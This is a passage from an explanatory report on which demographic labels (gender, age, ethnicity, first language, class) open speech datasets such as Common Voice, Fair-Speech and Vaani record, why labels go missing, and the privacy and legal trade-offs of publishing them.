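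The share of clips shows how much of the audio a developer can sort by gender, but the number of speakers matters more when comparing error rates. Rahman and ur Rehman concluded that version 23 could not support such comparisons. Version 25 has 25,078 clips, about 27 hours, from speakers labelled male, but they come from only 36 people.

The labels show that women recorded most of version 25. Even if every unlabelled clip came from a man, women would have recorded 62.7% of the clips. They recorded 99% of the clips labelled female or male, but their share of all clips is probably lower. Jahani and colleagues listened to 300 random unlabelled clips from version 24 and thought many sounded male. They did not publish a count and cautioned that the exercise was not a way to determine anyone's gender.

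Persian, which is related to Pashto, has the opposite imbalance. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* lists 70% of Persian clips as male, 6% as female and 23% as unlabelled. Pashto's proportions may have changed again, because it was still among the fastest-growing languages in version 26, released in June 2026.

### Which categories can speakers choose?

Garnerin and colleagues treated gender as binary because they found no mention of non-binary speakers in any of the 66 corpora. Some datasets have a third category, but its meaning varies. In *SPIRE-SIES*, for example, 0.5% of the speakers (about eight people) are listed as "other" because they did not specify their gender, not because they identified as non-binary.

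Common Voice originally offered "male", "female" and "other" as gender options. The Mozilla Foundation explains in *expanding gender options on common voice* that it chose these partly to match other datasets and partly for safety, since gender-diverse people face discrimination or violence in many of the places where it collects speech. It also acknowledges that the options were hurtful to many people.

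In February 2024, Common Voice renamed the field "Sex or Gender" and introduced six options:

- female/feminine
- male/masculine
- intersex
- transgender
- non-binary
- don't wish to say

Common Voice moved existing "female" and "male" labels to the corresponding new options, but deleted the "other" labels because it did not want to assume why people had chosen them. This was fairer to the contributors, but it removed the only label that distinguished these speakers. An earlier study by Attanasio and colleagues had used version 16 to compare "other" speakers with women and men, with between 8 and 86 "other" speakers per language. Researchers could not repeat the comparison on later releases unless those people returned to update their profiles.

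The new options still force some people to choose between accurate answers. A trans woman can select "female/feminine" or "transgender", but the dataset stores only one answer, so her record omits either that she is transgender or that she is a woman. The number of speakers labelled "transgender" is therefore a minimum for the number of transgender speakers. The version 25 datasheets for English and Pashto don't have a row for "intersex", even though they list other options that nobody chose.

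### How many speakers are transgender or non-binary?

The English dataset in version 25 has 11 speakers labelled transgender, with 156 clips, and 17 labelled non-binary, with 401 clips. At the dataset's average clip length, these clips total about 49 minutes of speech out of 3,766 hours. The Pashto dataset has no speakers with either label.

*STT4SG-350* reports that none of its 316 speakers identified as non-binary, but in a dataset this small, that is weak evidence that anyone was excluded. If one person in 200 would identify as non-binary, a random group of 316 people would include none about a fifth of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the low share in Common Voice English, where 28 of the 21,830 speakers who declared a gender (0.13%) chose "transgender" or "non-binary".

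*Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) audits six English datasets that researchers are likely to use to compare groups of speakers. It examines only gender identity, because speech datasets rarely record sexual orientation.

| Dataset | Speakers | Gender options | Share identified as queer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations v2 | About 5,567 | Five categories | 1.44% |
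| EdAcc | 122 | Speaker's own words | 0.82% |
| Common Voice 22 | 94,911 | Four categories | 0% |
| British Isles accents | 120 | Female or male | 0% |
| Fair-Speech | 593 | Female or male | 0% |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | Female or male | 0% |

The 1.44% in Casual Conversations v2, a Meta dataset with paid speakers, is about 80 people, and the 0.82% in EdAcc is one person. The gender options in Casual Conversations v2 separate cisgender men and women from transgender men and women, which avoids the problem with Common Voice's single "transgender" option.

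Sheppard and colleagues found no transgender or non-binary speakers in version 22 of Common Voice, whereas version 25 has 28. These speakers may have joined or updated their profiles in between, or the zero may be due to rounding, depending on which figures the auditors used. Mozilla Common Voice published the version 23 shares for English as whole percentages of clips, and 557 clips out of more than 2.5 million would round to zero.

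The audit argues that Common Voice's size and openness have not made it inclusive, since it has a smaller share of queer speakers than EdAcc despite having 778 times as many speakers overall. The comparison with EdAcc is weak because EdAcc's share comes from one person. The comparison with Casual Conversations v2 is stronger, but most Common Voice speakers don't give their gender, so the recordings may include queer speakers who aren't labelled.

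Dataset makers sometimes remove non-binary speakers. Sheppard and colleagues quote a paper whose researchers had few utterances from non-binary people and "chose to not include them, to not show skewed results". They attribute the decision to Fair-Speech, which would explain the zero for that dataset. Their citation instead points to a 2022 paper on the first Casual Conversations dataset, but the two papers have nearly identical titles, so this may be a mistake. Leaving out a small group can be reasonable when reporting an average error rate, but deleting its recordings from a dataset would prevent anyone from combining them with other recordings later.

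### Why more labels could be harmful

Sheppard and colleagues do not recommend collecting as many labels as possible. Voices are hard to anonymise, so a public recording labelled "transgender" could expose the speaker to anyone who recognises them. Developers could also use labelled recordings to build software that guesses people's gender identity or sexual orientation, or to imitate queer voices without permission. The researchers cite earlier abuses of other data, including attempts to predict sexual orientation from face photographs and the use of location data to target providers of trans healthcare.

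They also question whether fixed categories suit identities that can overlap or change. In a Palette of Transmasculine Voices, one of two specialised collections they examined for comparison, some of the 20 participants described themselves using combinations of "trans", "non-binary" and "masculine". A form that allows only one answer might discourage such people from taking part.

Both specialised collections recruited through social media, and the Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech Corpus also recruited by word of mouth. Recruiting this way takes longer than an open call but gives researchers time to build trust. The Mid-Atlantic corpus has only 14 speakers, and anyone who wants the recordings must first meet the lead researcher to discuss their plans. The transmasculine collection is free to download, but it is intended for voice coaching, and the audit lists it as unavailable for training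 or testing AI systems.

These precautions protect speakers but make it harder to find out whether speech technology works for them. Sheppard and colleagues consider even the 0–1.4% in the six larger datasets too little for reliable comparisons. Casual Conversations v2 is a partial compromise because its terms allow developers to test systems on the recordings but not to train them. Common Voice allows both. Its terms forbid attempts to identify speakers, but the datasheets list no ban on building software that guesses a speaker's gender.

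## Which ages and ethnic groups are recorded?

The surveys showed that far fewer datasets document age or ethnicity than gender. Dataset makers have recorded age as an exact number, a decade, a broader band or sometimes only a school grade.

Exact ages are most useful for children, whose voices can change noticeably within a year. *Samrómur Children* (Mena, Mollberg and colleagues, 2022) describes an Icelandic dataset that gives each child's age in years, so users can calculate separate error rates for six-year-olds and seven-year-olds. In a small community, however, an exact age combined with a gender, a dialect and a familiar voice could be enough to identify someone.

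Common Voice records age by decade, so a boy of 13 and a man of 18 are both labelled "teens", although they can sound very different. In version 25 of the English dataset, the age groups add up to 25,634 speakers, but only 23,096 people gave an age. Some speakers must appear in more than one group, perhaps because they turned 30 or 40 between recordings.

*Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset of voice commands from 593 paid speakers in the United States. Its age bands are 18–22, 23–30, 31–45 and 46–65. They widen from five years to 20, so older speakers' ages are recorded less precisely.

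An open-ended top age band can hide differences among the oldest speakers. OpenSLR describes the participants in one Icelandic release as aged from 6 to "80+", which doesn't separate people of 80 from people of 95. That distinction could matter for speech recognition. *WildElder* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a recogniser's error rates for Mandarin speakers in five-year age bands. The character error rate was 13.5% for everyone aged 70 or over, but combining the two oldest bands gives about 21% for people over 85. That group supplied only 160 of the 2,400 test sentences, so it has little effect on the average. Those sentences may also come from just a few people, so the 21% is a rough figure.

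Annotators estimated the ages in WildElder from video titles, on-screen text, what the speakers said about themselves, and how they looked and sounded. A speaker's stated age is good evidence, but voice alone is weak evidence. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reports that estimating age from speech is unreliable at the age thresholds cited in regulation.

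### Ages in Common Voice English and EdAcc

Mozilla Data Collective gives these figures for version 25 of Common Voice English. The last column leaves out clips without an age label.

| Age group | Speakers | Clips | Share of labelled clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teens | 3,237 | 151,017 | 9.1% |
| Twenties | 11,493 | 639,952 | 38.6% |
| Thirties | 5,348 | 357,223 | 21.6% |
| Forties | 2,631 | 240,317 | 14.5% |
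| Fifties | 1,584 | 133,561 | 8.1% |
| Sixties | 910 | 114,052 | 6.9% |
| Seventies | 365 | 17,522 | 1.1% |
| Eighties | 55 | 2,427 | 0.1% |
| Nineties | 11 | 305 | <0.1% |
| No age given | 76,628 | 918,028 | |

People in their twenties and thirties recorded 60% of the labelled clips. People aged 70 or over recorded 1.2%, or about 30 hours, although they make up more than a tenth of the population in both Britain and the United States. Speakers in their sixties recorded an average of 125 clips each, compared with 56 for speakers in their twenties. The number of speakers and the average number of clips per speaker both drop sharply above age 70.

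Jahani and colleagues report that speakers in their twenties and thirties recorded 79% of all clips in version 24 of Common Voice Pashto, while those aged 60 or over recorded less than 0.1%, or under three hours. Only 5.5% of the clips have no age label, but 42% have no gender label. Contributors who give their age may still withhold their gender, so users have to check each field separately.

Sanabria and colleagues report that the speakers in EdAcc, a collection of video calls in many English accents, are aged 18 to 65, with a mean age of 30. With a mean that low, few of the speakers can be older. If one in ten were 60, the others would have to average under 27.

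EdAcc contributors were asked for their age, ethnic background and education, but the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a popular data-sharing site, omits all three. Its columns do include accent, gender and first language. The University of Edinburgh states that all contributors agreed to share their demographic information publicly, so a lack of consent does not explain the omission. A developer who looked only at this copy could wrongly conclude that contributors were never asked for the missing information.

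### How voices change with age

Children have shorter and lighter vocal cords than adults, as Yu, Yao and colleagues (2020) explain in *The SLT 2021 children speech recognition challenge*, so their voices are higher. The resonances of the mouth and throat, which help listeners tell vowels apart, are higher too. Children's speech is also more variable, and younger children mispronounce more words. Mena and colleagues cite research that found children reach adult control of their speech movements at about 11 or 12.

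Older people often speak more quietly and slowly, sometimes with a tremor. *SeniorTalk* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lists unstable pitch and less precise articulation, and suggests that men's and women's voices become harder to tell apart. That would make a gender label guessed from the voice less reliable for an 80-year-old than for a 30-year-old.

### Children's datasets

CSRC is a set of Mandarin recordings released for a competition on recognising children's speech. MyST (My Science Tutor) contains conversations between American schoolchildren and a virtual science tutor.

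| Dataset | Language | Ages | Children | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRC, reading | Mandarin | 7–11 | 927 | 28.6 |
| CSRC, conversation | Mandarin | 4–11 | 54 | 29.5 |
| Samrómur Children | Icelandic | 4–17 | 3,175 | 131 |
| MyST | American English | About 8–11 | 1,371 | 393 |

The two parts of CSRC that record children have almost equal hours, but the reading part has 17 times as many speakers as the conversational part. Children recorded under two minutes each on average in the reading part and about 33 minutes each in the conversational part. CSRC also has 341 hours from 1,999 adults, so children supply only 15% of the training speech. The survey of 41 datasets lists three age groups for CSRC. These are probably the age ranges of its three parts (18–60, 7–11 and 4–11), two of which overlap.

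Samrómur Children has the most detailed age labels of the three datasets. It contains 74 hours of speech from girls and 52 from boys. For the test portion, Mena and colleagues selected five minutes from girls and five from boys at each age from 6 to 16. They left out ages 4, 5 and 17 because there was too little speech. Children of 10 and under read sentences of two to eight words, while those of 16 and over read sentences of up to 15, so comparisons between ages also reflect differences in text difficulty.

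MyST is larger, but its documentation is less detailed. *Kid-Whisper* (2023) notes that age and gender are not available for individual pupils, so researchers cannot use the labels to compare pupils by age or gender. *MY SCIENCE TUTOR (MyST)* (2023) gives the corpus size as 393 hours, while the catalogue entry *MyST Children's Conversational Speech* (2021) gives about 470. Pradhan, Cole and Ward (2024), in *My Science Tutor (MyST)*, describe the recordings as free for non-commercial use, which does not meet the formal definition of open data.

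*Best Practices and Considerations for Child Speech Corpus Collection and Curation* (Hansen, Dutta and Grand, 2025) reports that about 230 hours of MyST, a children's speech dataset, have transcripts. People's Speech, a general dataset, has about 130 times as much. The paper also compares 15 collections of children's speech, not all of them open. Nine are in American English, so the shortage of children's speech is probably worse in other languages.

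Very young children are even scarcer. Hansen and colleagues divide speech development into four stages: ages 1–3, 3–5, 5–8 and over 8. MyST covers essentially only children over 8. *ChildMandarin* (2024) is unusual in focusing on ages 3 to 5.

### Why is children's speech hard to publish?

A child cannot give consent alone. Hansen and colleagues write that researchers need a parent's agreement and an ethics board's approval, which can take months. They must also find and remove any names, schools or addresses that children mention. Once a recording is public, someone recorded as a child who objects at 18 cannot retrieve every copy.

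Researchers may have permission to record speech but not to publish it. For *PEDBench* (2026), a test of whether speech models can detect pronunciation errors, researchers recorded children under an agreement that let them use the speech to evaluate commercial recognisers but not release it. They plan to keep the children's speech as a private test set and can publish only their acted and synthetic recordings.

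Licences restrict how some existing datasets can be used. The licence of CMU Kids, an American collection, forbids sending the recordings to third parties, so PEDBench could not use it to test commercial models, which run on the companies' own servers.

Samrómur Children shows that children's speech can be published openly if the makers plan for it. Its makers built their own website instead of using Mozilla's, partly to control the consent forms, and required a guardian's consent for everyone under 18. They released the recordings under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use.

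### What exists for people over 65?

Older adults can consent for themselves, but few datasets focus on them. Chen and colleagues list 12 earlier collections, marking six as available and one as partly available. Their list leaves out *VOTE400* (2021), a Korean dataset.

Datasets often set a low minimum age for "elderly" speakers. AISHELL-ASR0060, which has 793 hours of Mandarin from 503 people, includes speakers from the age of 55. "55+" doesn't show how the ages are distributed, so someone looking for 80-year-olds could download the dataset and find mostly people in their sixties.

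The list has no available English dataset of older speakers from 2015 to 2024. The only available English collection on it, the Carolinas Conversations Collection, dates from 2011 and has more than 600 speakers aged 65 or over. A later dataset, elderLUCID, includes speakers aged up to 84 but is not available.

SeniorTalk, published in 2025, has 55.5 hours of conversation between 202 Mandarin speakers aged 75 to 85. Chen and colleagues describe it as balanced by gender, but they report 131 women and 69 men. They attribute the difference to women being easier to recruit, probably because women live longer. WildElder has 33.7 hours of speech, mostly from people aged 70 to 85, and includes some speakers over 90.

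Recruitment and quality checks also affect which older people a dataset includes. VOTE400 was collected with a South Korean government centre that supports older people living alone, so those who live with family are probably under-represented. The dataset also leaves out conversation that listeners could not understand because of noise or imprecise pronunciation. This improves the transcripts but may exclude the people whose speech is hardest to recognise automatically.

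### Which datasets record ethnicity?

EdAcc and Fair-Speech are among the few open datasets with self-reported ethnicity. EdAcc has only 122 speakers, with dozens of accents and first languages, so most ethnic groups in it are likely to be very small. Fair-Speech has seven categories:

| Ethnicity in Fair-Speech | Speakers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 180 | 30% |
| White | 124 | 21% |
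| Native American, American Indian, or Alaska Native | 105 | 18% |
| Asian, South Asian or Asian American | 82 | 14% |
| Hispanic, Latino or Spanish | 63 | 11% |
| Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | 22 | 4% |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 17 | 3% |

These shares differ greatly from those of the US population, which is sensible for a test set because small groups need enough speakers for a useful comparison. The counts add up to 593, so each person appears in only one category. Someone with a Black parent and a Korean parent would have only one of those backgrounds recorded.

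The categories also differ in their balance of women and men. Among Black speakers, men recorded many more utterances than women did, while among Asian speakers, women recorded more. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore mix the effects of ethnicity and gender.

Fair-Speech has no speakers over 65. Veliche and colleagues recorded some but left them out because there were too few. They also excluded non-binary speakers for the same reason.

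*FairLENS* (2024), a dataset for testing speech recognition in law enforcement, also has self-identified race, along with sex, age and accent.

The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) records one community. Veliche and colleagues describe it as interviews with dozens of Black people who speak African American Vernacular English. Its speech is far more natural than the commands in Fair-Speech, but it has no white speakers for comparison. One well-known study of racial gaps in error rates therefore paired it with Voices of California, another collection of interviews. The two sets differ in where and how researchers recorded people, as well as in the speakers' ethnicity.

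### Can another label stand in for ethnicity?

Few ethnicity labels are available, and accent is a poor substitute because many Black Americans do not speak African American Language, or use it only with certain people. Even if Common Voice listed African American English as an accent, a Black speaker with a standard American accent would have no reason to choose it. CORAAL would not help find such speakers either, because its makers looked for people who use African American Language. Fair-Speech labels 180 speakers as Black but does not record which of them use African American Language.

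The speakers in Sydney Speaks have Anglo-Celtic, Chinese, Greek and Italian backgrounds, according to Research Data Australia, a catalogue of research data. All are native speakers of Australian English, so recording only their nationality as "Australian" would not distinguish the four groups.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) uses recordings of 112 people from Washington State, in the north-western United States, who identified themselves as African American, Caucasian American, Asian American, ChicanX or Yakama (a Native American people). All 112 are native English speakers and long-term residents of the region, so their first language and region do not indicate which of the five groups they belong to.

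Casual Conversations, another Meta dataset, has labels for skin tone, which suit tests of software that analyses faces but are a poor substitute for ethnicity labels in speech research. A Tamil speaker from Chennai and an African American from Atlanta may have the same skin tone, but they belong to different ethnic groups and are likely to speak English quite differently. Any link between skin tone and the sound of a voice comes from the communities in which people learn to speak.

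Accent labels are still useful. A recogniser that fails on Nigerian-accented English will fail for many Nigerians, whatever ethnicity they report. But it is a mistake to report that result as a finding about Black speakers in general.

### Why don't ethnic categories transfer between countries?

Ethnic categories reflect a country's history of migration, conquest and law. The Fair-Speech scheme would probably classify Sydney's Greek, Italian and Anglo-Celtic speakers all as "White", which would hide most of the distinctions that Sydney Speaks was designed to study. The scheme also has no suitable category for Aboriginal Australians.

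Folake, the hypothetical Yoruba speaker from Lagos who moved to Glasgow, would have to choose "Black or African American". In Nigeria, that category would include nearly everyone and would not separate Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa speakers, whose English accents differ. In Glasgow, it would distinguish her from most of her neighbours but group her with people whose families have lived in the United States for centuries.

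"Asian" in everyday British English usually suggests a family background in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, while in the United States it more often suggests China, Korea or Vietnam. Combining British and American recordings under that label would mix groups whose spoken English has little in common.

Dataset makers could ask speakers to describe their ethnicity in their own words and also to choose from their country's usual categories. Researchers could then use the categories to compare speakers within one country and the descriptions to regroup speakers for international work.

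### Labels that are nearly always absent

Common Voice English has fields for a speaker's age, gender, accent and variety, but none for first language, education, social class or speech impairment.

Of the four, first language is the one other datasets record most often. EdAcc and Samrómur Children record it, and Fair-Speech gives it for 111 non-native English speakers and lists the other 482 as native speakers. Without this field, a user cannot tell whether someone whose accent is labelled "Canadian English" grew up speaking English, French or Punjabi.

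Education is rarer. EdAcc's makers asked about it, and the ICSI Meeting Corpus, an older collection of recorded meetings, includes it too.

Fair-Speech has an indirect measure of class under a confusing name. Its "geographic variation" field contains no places, only income:

| Annual income | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | 335 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 217 |
| Over $100,000 | 41 |

Income is an imperfect guide to class. A trainee doctor may earn less than an experienced plumber, and the way people speak depends partly on how they grew up. Researchers studying language and society chose the speakers for Sydney Speaks by social class as well as sex. For children's datasets, Hansen and colleagues recommend recording the family's socio-economic status and the parents' education.

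Although *Inclusivity of AI Speech in Healthcare* lists no datasets with impaired speech, ordinary datasets probably include some people who stutter or have had a stroke. Unless these speakers are labelled, nobody can measure how well a recogniser works for them. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, point out that errors can begin before transcription. Software that treats a pause as the end of speech may cut off someone who needs longer to find a word.

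*CANDOR* (2026) brings together 61 existing collections of specialised recordings, 31 of which contain dysarthric speech, which is slurred or weak because of nerve or muscle problems. Because 19 of the 31 prohibit redistribution, the project cannot offer all the audio as one download. It plans to publish a register of the collections, the code for combining them and instructions for dividing them into training and test sets. Researchers will still have to apply to the custodians of each restricted collection for its recordings.

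## Why are speaker labels missing, and which ways of collecting speech supply them?

Most speaker labels are missing because nobody asked the speakers about themselves. Dataset makers who take recordings from the internet usually have no practical way to ask. Those who rely on volunteers can ask but can't require an answer, while those who pay for recordings can turn away anyone who doesn't answer.

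### Found speech

YouTube supplies 69% of the speech data in the 95 datasets that Longpre, Singh and colleagues audited for *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024). Before 2018, the main sources were calling platforms, recruited speakers and audiobooks, but internet video has since overtaken all of them.

The percentage is a share of hours, so a single huge collection of YouTube audio, such as YODAS, could account for most of it. YouTube's share of datasets is probably much smaller.

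A YouTube video comes with a title, a channel name and sometimes subtitles, but no speaker labels. The channel's owner may not be the person talking, and a podcast can have several guests. Subtitles can indicate the language, but not anyone's age or accent. Asking the uploaders would be impractical, since YODAS would contain more than a million videos even if each lasted half an hour. GigaSpeech, which is partly YouTube audio, has no such labels either.

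Found speech is more likely to have labels when the speakers are well known. VoxPopuli's speaker information comes from the European Parliament's website. VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrities' voices from YouTube, has gender labels, according to Reid and Williams. Developers can therefore measure errors by speaker group more easily for politicians and celebrities than for little-known people who post videos online.

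Reid and Williams also checked whether the speakers had agreed to be in a dataset. The speakers in VoxCeleb had not. LibriVox volunteers had agreed to record audiobooks, but not to have their voices used in a speech dataset. Asking speakers their age would also mean telling them about the dataset, and some might object.

For audiobooks, though, it was at least possible to ask the readers about their accents. LibriSpeech has 2,484 readers, and its speaker file gives their names. Contacting them through LibriVox would have been slow, and many would not have replied, but even a few hundred answers would have been useful. Found speech appeals to collectors partly because they can process it without dealing with any speakers.

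### Volunteers

Common Voice lets volunteers decide whether to give their age, gender and accent. Jahani and colleagues write that optional questions protect privacy and make it easier to take part, but leave the make-up of the dataset uncertain. The labels depend on who was willing to answer as well as who took part. Someone whose accent attracts ridicule may be happy to read sentences aloud but reluctant to name the accent.

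A few volunteers also record most of the speech. In version 24 of the Pashto dataset, the Gini coefficient for clips per speaker is 0.941, the same as if 393 of the 6,654 speakers had recorded an equal number of clips each and the rest had recorded none. The share of clips with labels therefore depends largely on whether the most active volunteers filled in their profiles.

Imagine a dataset with 100 volunteers, ten of whom record 1,000 clips each while the other 90 record ten each:

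| Who fills in the form | Speakers with labels | Clips with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ten most active | 10% | 92% |
| Only the other 90 | 90% | 8% |

In the first case, the dataset seems almost fully labelled, but a developer could compare the accents of only ten people. In the second, a developer could compare 90 people, but would have only about 40 seconds of speech from each, assuming clips of average length for Pashto. The real Pashto dataset is closer to the first case, so most of its clips have a gender label although almost none of its speakers do.

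Jahani and colleagues recommend recruiting more people from under-represented age groups and encouraging volunteers to complete their profiles. Reminding the few hundred most active volunteers would be an easy way to label more clips, but it would add few people to any comparison. One of Reid and Williams's interviewees suggested showing every new speaker a short, easy form before the first recording. This would also reach occasional contributors, though some would give up when they saw the form.

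### Paid recruitment

Organisations that pay for recordings can choose the speakers and require them to answer questions about themselves. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset collected this way, with 31,255 hours of spontaneous speech from 158,441 people in 165 Indian districts. The Indian Institute of Science, the technology park ARTPARK and Google DeepMind created the dataset and hired three companies to find and record the speakers.

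The project selected districts instead of languages. Its makers used the 2011 census to find districts that would together cover as many languages as possible, and aimed for about 200 hours in most of them. The contract asked for:

- at least 800 speakers per district, with a balance of women and men
- ages spread evenly from 20 to 70
- no more than 15 minutes of speech per person
- speakers native to the postcode area, as shown by an identity document

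Local coordinators travelled around each district and helped people register. Speakers then described a series of pictures in the language they used at home. Pictures suit people who cannot read and languages with no writing system, and they don't impose a standard vocabulary.

Software rejected contradictory answers, such as a postcode that didn't match the state or a 30-year-old's claim to have lived somewhere for 40 years. Reviewers from the same district also listened to a sample of recordings and judged whether the speaker sounded local. This could catch people from elsewhere, but it could also exclude a genuine resident with an unusual accent.

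The rule on gender worked. Women are 52.8% of the speakers, men are 47.2%, and 0.04% (about 63 people) identified as "other". The rule on age did not:

| Age | Share under the contract | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 20% | 61.2% |
| 30–40 | 20% | 17.1% |
| 40–50 | 20% | 11.1% |
| 50–60 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 60–70 | 20% | 3.7% |
| Over 70 | 0% | 0.15% |

Speakers in their twenties make up 61% of the total, far more than their share of India's adults, even though the country has a young population. Coordinators may have found young people easier to recruit for a task on a phone. Graduates are 34% of the speakers, while postgraduates and people who left school before the tenth grade together make up only about 13%, even though the task required no reading. These imbalances suggest that a quota written into a contract also needs to be enforced.

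Vaani is so large that even its small groups include many speakers. About 5,900 people, or 3.7% of its speakers, are aged 60 to 70, compared with 910 speakers in their sixties in Common Voice English.

The 15-minute limit prevents the concentration found in Pashto. Because speakers average just under 12 minutes each, the limit keeps the Gini coefficient for speaking time at or below about 0.21.

Paying for answers doesn't guarantee that they reach the public. Pulikodan and colleagues list the facts that the companies had to collect about each speaker, and separately the fields released with each recording:

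| Fact about the speaker | Collected | On the list of released fields |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Yes | Yes |
| Language of the recording and other languages known | Yes | Yes |
| State, district and postcode | Yes | Yes |
| Places lived and years in each | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Education | Yes | No |
| Socio-economic status | Yes | No |
| Ethnicity, caste or religion | No | No |

The paper gives the overall distribution of age, education and socio-economic status, but if the list is complete, users can't calculate separate error rates for older or poorer speakers. Age may be recoverable, because the companies had to record everywhere a speaker had lived since birth. The sample answer in the contract is 25 years in New Delhi and 25 in Mumbai, which adds up to an age of 50.

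IndicVoices is the closest comparison. Pulikodan and colleagues list it as having 23,700 hours of read and spontaneous speech from 51,000 people in 22 languages. That is about 28 minutes per person, more than twice Vaani's average, but IndicVoices has fewer speakers overall. India also officially recognises 22 languages, and earlier Indian datasets have mostly concentrated on those.

Vaani sampled by district and collected speech in 105 languages, but in unequal amounts. Hindi has 48% of the hours, while 57 languages have less than ten hours each and 26 of those have less than one. Sampling by place will find languages that a project wouldn't have thought to list, but unlike setting quotas by language, it can't guarantee a useful amount of each.

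The same comparison includes 20 Indian datasets besides Vaani and gives no speaker count for five of them. One is Shrutilipi, whose makers matched existing public audio with text. Another is Common Voice, but its missing count is misleading because Mozilla publishes the number of speakers for each language.

### How derived datasets lose labels

A dataset built from an older one reuses its recordings but may not keep the speaker labels. This has happened in several ways with LibriVox and the datasets built from it.

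LibriVox seems to have had some information about accents. Agnew and colleagues found accent documentation for two of their four speech datasets, and LibriVox must be one of them because they found none for Common Voice or GigaSpeech. LibriSpeech, which was built from LibriVox recordings, has labels for gender but not for accent, so the gender information was carried over without the accent information. LibriVox doesn't document age, so LibriSpeech had no age information to carry over.

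When a dataset reuses recordings from another, its speaker labels depend on the original reader numbers. VOiCES selected a gender-balanced subset of LibriSpeech using LibriSpeech's speaker file, which lists each reader's gender. If a derived dataset keeps the original numbers, anyone can look up a reader's gender in that file. If it renumbers the readers or stores only audio and text, the labels still exist, but users can't tell which recordings they apply to.

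Merging datasets can also remove speaker labels. LibriSpeech and Common Voice, for example, use different gender categories. A developer training a recogniser on both needs only the recordings and transcripts, so the easiest solution is to drop the gender column.

Labels can also disappear when someone uploads a dataset to a new site, as happened with EdAcc on Hugging Face.

Longpre and colleagues found that licence information is lost in a similar way, as people repeatedly repackage and relicense datasets without passing on the original documentation. Their annotators sometimes had to follow a chain of code repositories, websites and papers to find a dataset's origin. For 55% of the hours of speech, the dataset's licence was looser than the terms of its source, or missing. People have a strong reason to keep track of licences, which affect whether a company can be sued. Few users ask for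 speaker labels, so these are unlikely to be better preserved.

Sometimes the documentation disappears. One of Reid and Williams's interviewees had put datasets on a university server, but the IT department shut it down and told the team to host them elsewhere. A persistent identifier, which leads users to a dataset's current location even after it moves, would reduce this problem, but only three of the nine datasets that Reid and Williams examined had one.

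### When is it better to leave a label out?

Some dataset makers leave labels out to protect speakers' privacy. A voice is already personal information, and each added label reduces the number of people it could belong to.

Suppose that Folake, the hypothetical Yoruba speaker, had moved to a Scottish town of 20,000 people instead of to Glasgow. About 10,000 of them are women. If one woman in eight is in her thirties, that leaves 1,250, and if one in 100 of those has a Nigerian background, about 12 remain. Her exact age would probably narrow it down to one or two. Anyone who knew the town could then work out who she was, and software could confirm it by comparing the recording with a video that gives her name. (The proportions are invented, and the calculation assumes that they are unrelated.)

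If the label said "Scotland" instead of naming the town, the same proportions would leave about 3,400 women who match. Broader labels therefore make the speaker harder to identify, although a friend would still recognise her voice.

Vaani illustrates this risk. It has less than two minutes of Kuki, a language of north-eastern India, all from one district. Speakers average about 12 minutes each, so the Kuki speech probably comes from one person. The released fields include that person's gender, postcode, other languages and places of residence. Pulikodan and colleagues obtained consent, replaced names with anonymous numbers and removed personal information from the recordings, but a neighbour might still recognise the speaker from the released fields.

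Some speakers are in danger simply because they belong to a particular group. Reid and Williams give as examples a Uyghur speaker in China and an Arabic speaker in New York after the attacks of September 2001. A listener might recognize such a person's accent without a label, but would have to listen to the recordings one by one, whereas anyone could use labels to list every Uyghur speaker in the dataset in seconds.

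Disguising the voice is a poor alternative. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues report that techniques for anonymizing speech have limited success and can greatly reduce its quality. A disguise strong enough to hide the speaker might also remove the accent features that a developer wants to test. The researchers prefer to cut any passage in which speakers reveal who they are, from both the audio and the transcript. Many dataset creators remove such passages only from the transcript.

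The privacy argument is much stronger for some labels than for others. LibriSpeech publishes its readers' names, so withholding their decade of birth would protect them very little. Health and ethnicity are more sensitive, especially in a small community. Dataset makers can leave these labels out of the public download and give them only to researchers who apply. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues ask makers to state whether they hold such restricted data and how to request it.

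### What does European law allow?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of personal data. Article 9 forbids organisations to process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or scientific research with legal safeguards. Age and gender are not special categories, but an accent or first-language label could fall under the stricter rule if it reveals someone's ethnic origin.

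The GDPR lets dataset makers publish ethnicity labels in an open dataset if the speakers explicitly agree. Speakers can later withdraw their consent, but this achieves little once the file is public. Publishing these labels is harder still for found speech, because its collectors have usually had no contact with the speakers and so have no consent to rely on.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a separate rule for detecting bias to the EU's AI Act. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, dates the changes to 27 July 2026. The new Article 4a, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets providers of high-risk AI systems "exceptionally process special categories of personal data" when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers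 in January 2026 to keep the strict necessity requirement.

DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the conditions for using sensitive data to correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must pseudonymise the sensitive data (replace names with codes, for example), control and document who has access, and keep it from other parties. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

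Many AI systems used in employment, education and justice are high-risk, so a recogniser that transcribes job interviews for automatic scoring might count as part of one. Article 4a also covers other AI systems, with conditions, when bias is likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. It permits testing but doesn't impose a general duty to test.

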